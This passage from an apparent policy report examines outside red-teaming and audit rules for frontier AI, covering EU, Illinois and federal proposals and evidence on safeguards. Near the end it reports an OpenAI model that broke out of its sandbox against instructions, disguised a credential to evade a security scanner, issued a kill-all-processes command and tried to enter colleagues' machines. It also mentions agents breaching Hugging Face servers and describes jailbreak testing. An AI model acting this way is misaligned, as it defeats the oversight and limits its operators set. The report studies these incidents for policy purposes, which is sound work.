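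| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Even at the highest level of audit reached today, an auditor takes a good deal on trust. A law that required "an independent audit" without specifying the level could lead to anything from a review of the company's paperwork to months of investigation, and the company could use the same words for both in a press release.

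Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers. They also want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between the industry and an audit firm, in either direction, would face a waiting period. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the firms auditing American public companies, could withdraw accreditation. The paper also recommends that findings expire when the facts behind them change, because an update can make an audit misleading within days.

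The paper treats auditors' pay as an unsolved problem and calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In a field experiment in India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them, which suggests that payment matters. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and that would probably gain business from an audit requirement. That is no reason to doubt their description of current contracts, which some of them know first-hand.

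### Europe's clause on outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to have independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time to do the work.

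A signatory can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risk has already passed a full assessment. The second is when the signatory searched early for testers, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

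The exception for similar models spares companies from repeating expensive tests after a minor update, but it relies on the developer's own comparison. The exception for a failed search is more worrying, because a company that wanted to avoid outsiders could advertise a badly paid job with a tight deadline and truthfully record that nobody suitable applied. Few people can both judge a virology protocol and meet a laboratory's security rules, and some of them already work for developers. The AI Office would need to check the advertisement as well as the outcome.

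The signatory also chooses its own evaluator. The Code makes the findings harder to withhold, because the signatory's Model Report to the AI Office must include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain why no outside evaluator took part. The Commission can also do its own testing, so an evaluator who was lenient with a client would run some risk of being exposed.

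### What Illinois's audit covers

Illinois went further than any other American state when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The Act calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and those requirements concern what the company writes, publishes and does. No clause requires the auditor to test a model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) accurately describes an audit of the developers' compliance. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) overstates the audit's scope when it describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits "of AI models".

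The law covers developers of the same size as California's SB 53 does and gives them much the same duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. From 1 January 2028, these developers must also hire an auditor every year to check their compliance, a requirement that California dropped from its own bill.

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will red-team every new model for two weeks before release. An auditor who finds that they had only one week must report the deviation if it is material, along with the company's explanation. If the biologists had the full two weeks but spent them on obvious questions that any model would refuse, the company has kept its promise. The auditor can criticise the company's internal controls, but the law does not require an assessment of whether the test was any good.

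A compliance audit still helps answer the charge that red-teaming is theatre. The auditor can compare the published summary with the unredacted records, and would notice if a company had announced tests it never ran or had left out bad results. Outsiders reading a system card currently cannot make this comparison.

The Act's rules on independence are decent but incomplete. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in advanced-model safety and must list its conflicts of interest. But the developer selects the auditor and can replace it the next year, so a firm that writes a harsh report in 2028 may lose the contract in 2029. The law sets no minimum term to protect the auditor from this.

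The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The Act doesn't mention interviewing staff or using the model, though an auditor might argue that judging internal controls requires both. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no notes away.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, and it can keep the redactions even when officials ask for access. Regulators may see no more than the public does, even though the law's main innovation is to let an outsider see the unredacted material. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins'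 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Proposals for licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have outsiders judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action.

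The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts the biggest developers into two tiers. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a yearly audit much like Illinois's, although the bill gives the auditor access to personnel and systems as well as documents. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

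The verifier would continuously assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including risk from models used only in-house. The bill does not explicitly require red-teaming. But licence applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they will use, and it is hard to see how anyone could certify a safeguard as adequate without attacking it or closely checking how others had.

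Several provisions deal with the pressures on a private tester. The verifier would report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months, so the developer could not edit the findings before officials read them. Each report would have to mention any material limit on the verifier's access. The verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It would have a strong reason to put problems in writing, because it would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

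According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days. No American law discussed so far connects an outside finding so directly to someone who can stop a release.

The developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed organisations and pay for the work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* presents this as a strength, because a free market of verifiers would attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. Such a market may well attract better people than civil-service salaries would. But very few companies will reach the upper tier, and a verifier with two clients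 of equal size would lose half its income if one left. Former employees of a developer may also hold shares in it or hope to return. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to regulation and requires a yearly government report on whether the verifiers are independent.

Its standard is also difficult to apply. Safeguards are acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might be able to estimate how often an attack succeeds, but it would also have to weigh a cure for some disease against a small chance of mass death. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer would have reason to hire the more optimistic one.

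The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, and its sponsors name the Illinois law as one of its targets. If Congress passed it soon, Illinois's audit might never take place.

| Rule or proposal | What the outsider judges | Who picks the outsider | Who gets the findings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The model, for each systemic risk | The developer | The AI Office, through the Model Report | Applies to signatories |
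| Illinois's Act | Whether the company follows the law and its own framework | The developer | The public and the state, after redaction | Audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Whether the company follows its own framework | The developer | The public and government, after redaction | In committee in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Whether the precautions are adequate | The developer, from a licensed pool | The government and the developer simultaneously | In committee in September 2026 |

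Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. The proposal is not yet a bill. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an incumbent designs to suit itself. Heavy testing requirements are indeed easier for a rich company to meet, but the resident evaluators would also monitor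 Anthropic.

All these plans assume that enough competent assessors exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to an OpenAI proposal, which describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the institutions that would do the assessing. Congress could pass the override quickly, but building a good verifier would take years. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem by starting the verification duty a year after the first verifier with room for clients gets its licence, so the duty would not begin if nobody qualified.

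### Public exercises

Public contests draw on people whom no developer selected. In October 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming event, with NIST's support, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Teams attacked several AI products, including Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's video generator. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to Will Knight's August 2025 WIRED article, *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*. They also found that parts of NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI were too loosely defined to help them.

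NIST never published the report. People involved told Knight that it was one of several AI documents the agency withheld for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration, but NIST has not confirmed that motive. The details match the autumn 2024 exercise that a tester described on the Williams College website. No contract prevented publication, and the testers were independent of the developers. But they had no control over the report, and a public agency was able to withhold unfavorable findings, just as a company could.

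The later contest that CAISI ran with Gray Swan had a better outcome. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. CAISI published the main results. Because so many people started separately, their attempts were also closer to a large set of independent trials than a small expert team's would be. But the organisers still decide what counts as a win and which systems to include, and an open contest is poorly suited to testing whether a model will provide a working recipe for a pathogen.

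### Legal protection for independent researchers

People who test a product without an invitation take a legal risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers' terms of service forbid much of what a red-teamer does, and that companies enforce those terms by suspending accounts. Some researchers therefore avoid certain subjects or keep quiet about what they find. The paper proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and not to close their accounts.

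Both promises matter, because a researcher who is protected from lawsuits can still lose access to the model. Supporters of AI research asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would let testers get round technical barriers without breaking copyright law. In October 2024 the office declined to recommend it, largely because the problems the researchers described came from the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not have changed.

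One argument against protecting testers is that a monitoring system cannot distinguish a researcher extracting instructions for a nerve agent from a criminal doing the same, and a broad safe harbour would give every offender an excuse. Requiring researchers to register first would help, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and if the developer decides, it may exclude its critics. Protection could also leave customers without compensation if a well-meaning test exposes their private data. Brundage and colleagues accept this point and favour narrow safe harbours that depend on the tester following established practice and leave no gap in liability.

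Europe's Code contains a version of this compromise. After releasing a model, a signatory must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These terms meet most of the objections, but they protect only evaluators the company has admitted, so they don't cover a student who finds a flaw using an ordinary account.

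### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on people inside a company who will answer their questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about contact with outside evaluators. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

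OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what they had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals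 had discouraged open disagreement inside the company, and they urged it to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

Both accounts could be true, because an employee can break a rule on confidential information while talking to an evaluator. The public cannot judge whether the rule was clear, whether the three employees broke it, or whether OpenAI would have fired them had the messages been flattering. Chan reports no document that would settle any of this. Outside scrutiny at OpenAI continued after the dismissals. Two weeks later, METR reported that its test of the company's internal monitoring had found gaps, and OpenAI widened the coverage.

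Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's email. Existing law protects them only in part. California's SB 53 covers certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator, even one the company invited. The FRONTIER Act would entitle a licensed verifier to speak to personnel, which would at least give those conversations a legal basis. A developer could do much the same today by putting in writing, before the evaluators arrive, what its staff may tell them.

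## Pressure to test where no law requires it

Much of the outside testing of unreleased AI models is not required by law. Developers let government institutes and private evaluators test their models because they expect legislation, fear lawsuits, want contracts or have publicly promised access. These pressures can disappear within months, and the fear of lawsuits sometimes gives a company a reason not to test.

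### Reports and promises

The 2023 US executive order may have led some companies to test their models, because a company that had run no tests would have had to admit that. The survey answers that could show whether this happened remain secret.

Companies also promise testing when they expect a law. In July 2023 leading AI companies made the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which include "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for misuse, societal risks and national security. They said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made similar commitments and agreed to publish safety frameworks.

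A public promise to publish safety reports makes a missing report easier to notice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of the company's promises to the US government and at an international summit. The 2023 pledge covers only models more powerful than the existing frontier, but Google could hardly argue that it didn't apply, because the company was advertising this model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published a model card in April. The only penalty was bad publicity, and the risk of it had not been enough to make Google publish a report by launch day.

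### Holding companies to their word

Large developers are legally bound by the promises in their published frameworks in California, and from 2027 in New York. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was over how to read the framework's wording.

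How much such a law can achieve depends on what companies promise in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk, to specify the capability level at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

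These scores measure documents, and a company may test more thoroughly than its framework requires. But an attorney general can enforce only what the company wrote down. If a company promises "appropriate" red-teaming before release, almost any exercise will satisfy that promise.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. In February 2026, a month after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It said that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes affected how the companies respond to bad test results more than the testing itself. Anthropic still publishes long accounts of its red-teaming, but fewer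 of its promises now depend on the results.

### Courts, insurers and customers

In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done. If every competitor red-teams its models to see whether they will help with cyberattacks, a company that never did will struggle to defend itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns clients that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care".

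Lawsuits have begun, but the best-known one may not settle how much testing a developer must do. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs allege that the company violated California's computer-fraud statute and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A court could decide those claims without considering how well OpenAI had red-teamed the agents. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Expecting such claims gives a company a motive to test, but the warning doesn't show that Anthropic ran any particular test for that reason.

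Insurers can ask about testing before anything goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, ties insurance for AI agents to a standard that includes adversarial testing. It insures businesses against what their agents do, so any pressure on the developers of the underlying models is indirect.

Governments can also set conditions as customers. In 2026, California began setting up a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, which Ropes & Gray cite as an example of a standard that could shape expectations well beyond its original purpose. But a government buyer may want fewer safeguards. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google's model was now available to the Pentagon for "all lawful use", and that Google had agreed to adjust the model's safety settings at the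 government's request. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its own safety settings. If Google loosens the settings for the military, earlier red-teaming of the public version will be a poor guide to how the military version behaves.

Large markets have a similar effect. A developer selling a frontier model in Europe has to test it under the AI Act, and if it sells the same model everywhere, customers outside Europe benefit from the test too. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all red-teaming before they signed the European code, so it is hard to identify a test that exists because of European rules.

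### The order of June 2026

The strongest recent pressure came from a US administration that had promised not to regulate. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order asks developers to let the government test their systems but does not require them to do any testing themselves.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask officials whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer than the partners.

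The order sets a maximum for this access but no minimum, so a developer that offered only two days would still be taking part. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that posed no threat to computer networks but gave excellent advice on growing pathogens would not qualify.

Section 3(c) bars reading the framework as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under that section, but not their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

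| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an export-control directive |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies |
| 9 July | General release of GPT-5.6 |
| 3 August | A White House official confirms that the voluntary framework is final |
| 4 August | Officials show it to companies behind closed doors |
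| 10 September | The framework remains unpublished |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports that an unpublished government directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for anyone who was not a US national. Anthropic disabled both models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after the company added safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

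This is the clearest case of government pressure leading to a repair, which was a filter against the jailbreak that had prompted the controls. Anthropic might well have fixed the jailbreak anyway, but it probably would not have kept its two best products off the market until it finished.

White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for about a month and had not expected them to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). General release came 13 days after the limited one. The White House cleared the launch after technical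 testing and talks with OpenAI executives, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). Neither of the last two articles describes the tests or their results.

### Voluntary on paper

All this happened before the voluntary framework existed. In early August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was ready but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. More than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, sent representatives to the meeting on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that officials disclosed the details only to the companies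 present and that the framework covers only closed models, leaving out those whose weights anyone can download.

In the same report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at the research centre CSET, calls the arrangement a system of "soft compliance". Ji thinks the programme is voluntary in name, but that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security.

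OpenAI called its limited launch voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). It also objected to making such launches standard practice, the Free Press Journal reported. When the limits ended, a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

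Both the official's account of the law and Ji's account of the bargaining are right. OpenAI agreed to the limit two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models off the market. It had every reason to expect serious consequences if it refused, although its case doesn't show what would have happened.

This pressure is strong but hard to predict. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the action against Anthropic. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't run the relevant tests in advance, so it can only hand over the model and wait. Participating companies seem to accept this. On 30 September, Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted cybersecurity organisations and said it was participating in the government's pre-release process, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's new frontier AI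 model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026).

### A secret standard and its judge

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A coalition of groups from left and right had called for its release. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read it. Officials had largely left open-source developers out when they previewed the framework. Those developers are exempt for now, but if the exemption ends, their competitors will have had several months' head start.

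The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the NSA's role. The order assigns the benchmark jointly to the Treasury, the War Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security, and requires the NSA's director to consult other officials before designating a model. But they all work for the same administration, and outsiders can't see the benchmark.

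Keeping test questions secret makes sense because developers can't train a model to pass a test they have never seen. But the government could publish the threshold, the kinds of skill the benchmark measures and the rules for choosing trusted partners without revealing any questions.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess, so they would be well placed to resist a developer. But the complaint is about the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and the centres may hesitate to tell it that its benchmark is wrong because they depend on defence agencies for contracts.

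### The September accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a further set of promises at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

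In principle, the accord addresses a weakness of many testing rules by naming someone who must receive the findings and make sure the company acts on them. But Infosecurity Magazine's account mentions no minimum access for the evaluator and no duty to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside evaluators, so that part of the accord may change little for them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Like the promises of 2023, the accord mentions possible later legislation. It followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments,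 which gave the companies an obvious reason to agree to something before Congress acted.

### Would developers have tested anyway?

Developers red-teamed their models before any government told them to. OpenAI had outsiders attack its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022. That August, it began recruiting experts to test GPT-4, more than a year before the first American order on red-teaming.

The commercial motives that lead companies to test can also lead them to cut testing short or do it badly when a launch is close. Duball summarises a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that executives pressed for faster testing. The testing reportedly went ahead without adequate security checks.

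The revocation of the 2023 order in January 2025 is a rough test of how much federal pressure mattered. If the order had been the main reason for testing, there should have been less of it afterwards. The best-documented government programme continued. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported in May that CAISI, the federal testing centre, had been evaluating OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The total isn't broken down by year, so testing could have slowed in 2025.

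Google and Microsoft agreed to give the centre early access that same month, when Anthropic's Mythos was worrying US officials. No new rule required this, and the executive order was still weeks away, but the companies knew an order was likely. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on it before Trump signed. Fear of a rule may have contributed to the agreements, but concern about Mythos seems to have mattered more.

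Disclosure declined more than testing after the federal order was revoked. Two months after the revocation, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and xAI launched Grok 4 in July but did not publish a card until August. The companies that made the 2023 promises had agreed to keep them until regulation replaced them, so the promises should have mattered more once the order was gone.

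These cases fit the view that companies publish less without pressure, but three launches in a fiercely competitive year are weak evidence. A missing card also doesn't prove that no tests were run. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing far more about their red-teaming than in 2023. But the European duty to test and the Californian duty to publish were in force by then, so the later improvement isn't evidence of what companies do when no law applies. On this evidence, pressure has had more effect on when developers release a model and how much they disclose than on whether they red-team at all.

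### When a company is better off not knowing

Fear of lawsuits can discourage testing, because a written finding may later prove that the company knew about the danger. Ropes & Gray raise this risk for the clearinghouse that the June order created, where companies share software vulnerabilities with the government. A court might order a participant to hand over that data, although a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may give some protection.

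An invented example shows when the risk outweighs the benefit. A model has a hidden flaw with a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of damage. A test that would find the flaw costs $0.5 million, and a repair that cuts the chance of an accident to 0.1% costs another $1 million. If the company never tested, the victims must prove that it should have known about the flaw, and they win 40% of the time. If they can produce a written finding of a flaw that the company left unrepaired, they win 90% of the time.

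| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Does not test | 1% × 40% × $1 billion = $4 million |
| Tests and repairs the flaw | $1.5 million + 0.1% × 40% × $1 billion = $1.9 million |
| Tests, cannot repair it, releases anyway | $0.5 million + 1% × 90% × $1 billion = $9.5 million |

Testing is the cheapest choice if the company can repair what it finds. If it can't, and releases the model anyway, it would have saved money by not testing. Let *q* be the chance that a repair is possible. The expected cost of testing, in millions of dollars, is then 1.9*q* + 9.5(1 − *q*), which is less than 4 only if *q* is above about 72%. Makers of ordinary software can often count on odds like that, but flaws in AI models are harder to repair, so AI developers often can't. The company could also hold the model back, but it would then lose the launch.

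The calculation changes if courts start to expect testing from every careful developer. Suppose victims then win 90% of the time against a company that never tested. Not testing now costs $9 million, and testing saves money whenever the chance of a repair is above about 7%. If voluntary testing became a standard of care, which Ropes & Gray present to their clients as a risk, companies would therefore lose most of the financial advantage of not knowing about flaws.

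A legislature could instead bar plaintiffs from using red-team findings in court. If victims won only 40% of the time even against a company that had found the flaw, testing would pay above about 19%. But victims would lose their best proof that the company knew about the flaw, and a company that found one it could not fix would have less reason to withhold the model.

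## Whether testing has made AI systems safer

Several years of testing have exposed flaws that developers then repaired, and the safeguards on some products have become much harder to defeat. Test results have occasionally changed how a company released a model. It is much harder to show that testing has reduced harm in the world, and in 2026 several safety tests themselves caused harm.

### Flaws found and repaired

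A repair is good evidence that testing made a system safer only if somebody tests the system again afterwards, and published accounts often omit the retest. Anthropic's figure for its repaired Fable 5 covered only one known jailbreak. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a fuller account. It concerns an internal model that works alone for long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

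OpenAI's usual tests missed problems that appeared once the company began limited internal use of the model. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post some results only on Slack, an office messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which said to post them on a public website. To do so, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, the model disguised a login credential and wrote in its reasoning that it did this so a security scanner would not recognise it.

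OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

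The retest is hard to assess because OpenAI gives no rates and decided for itself what counted as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. In another, the model tried to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI also warns in a footnote that a replay may not provoke the original behaviour, because the model's choices vary and the reconstructed environment is imperfect, so the behaviour's absence in a replay doesn't prove that the repair worked.

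Outsiders have also prompted fixes, as government testers and METR did at OpenAI. Testing clearly helps remove flaws, but users also need to know roughly how many remain.

A developer could estimate how many flaws its testing has missed by using two teams that don't share their findings. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including five that the first also found. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it found the same proportion of all flaws, there are 60 in total, and the teams have missed 30 of them. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. If the developer fixed the 30 known flaws, the repairs would look impressive in a system card, but at least 30 flaws would remain.

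### How much harder safeguards are to defeat

Some of the best figures on successive models come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for many different harmful requests, in every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Since every system's safeguards could be defeated, the useful measure is how long an expert needs to defeat them.

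The time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse rose steeply between two leading systems that the institute tested, which were released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It attributes the increase to extra layers of defence, including safety training, filters that monitor conversations in real time, and faster repair of new jailbreaks.

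This is real progress, but the comparison involves only two systems. Part of the gain may also come from fixing a well-known vulnerability, which is easier than stopping a new attack. Seven hours would discourage a curious amateur more than a well-funded group. The institute adds that its test measures whether the model complies, not whether the answer is accurate or a novice could use it.

Protection improved much less elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even on a well-defended model, the institute often found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were the least protected. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer can't repair copies that other people run.

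Public attack competitions help explain why protection is so uneven. The institute took attacks from a competition it ran with Gray Swan, measured how often they worked against various models, and compared the results with the models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge. The scores accounted for under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, which is encouraging for lawmakers because a law can require effort.

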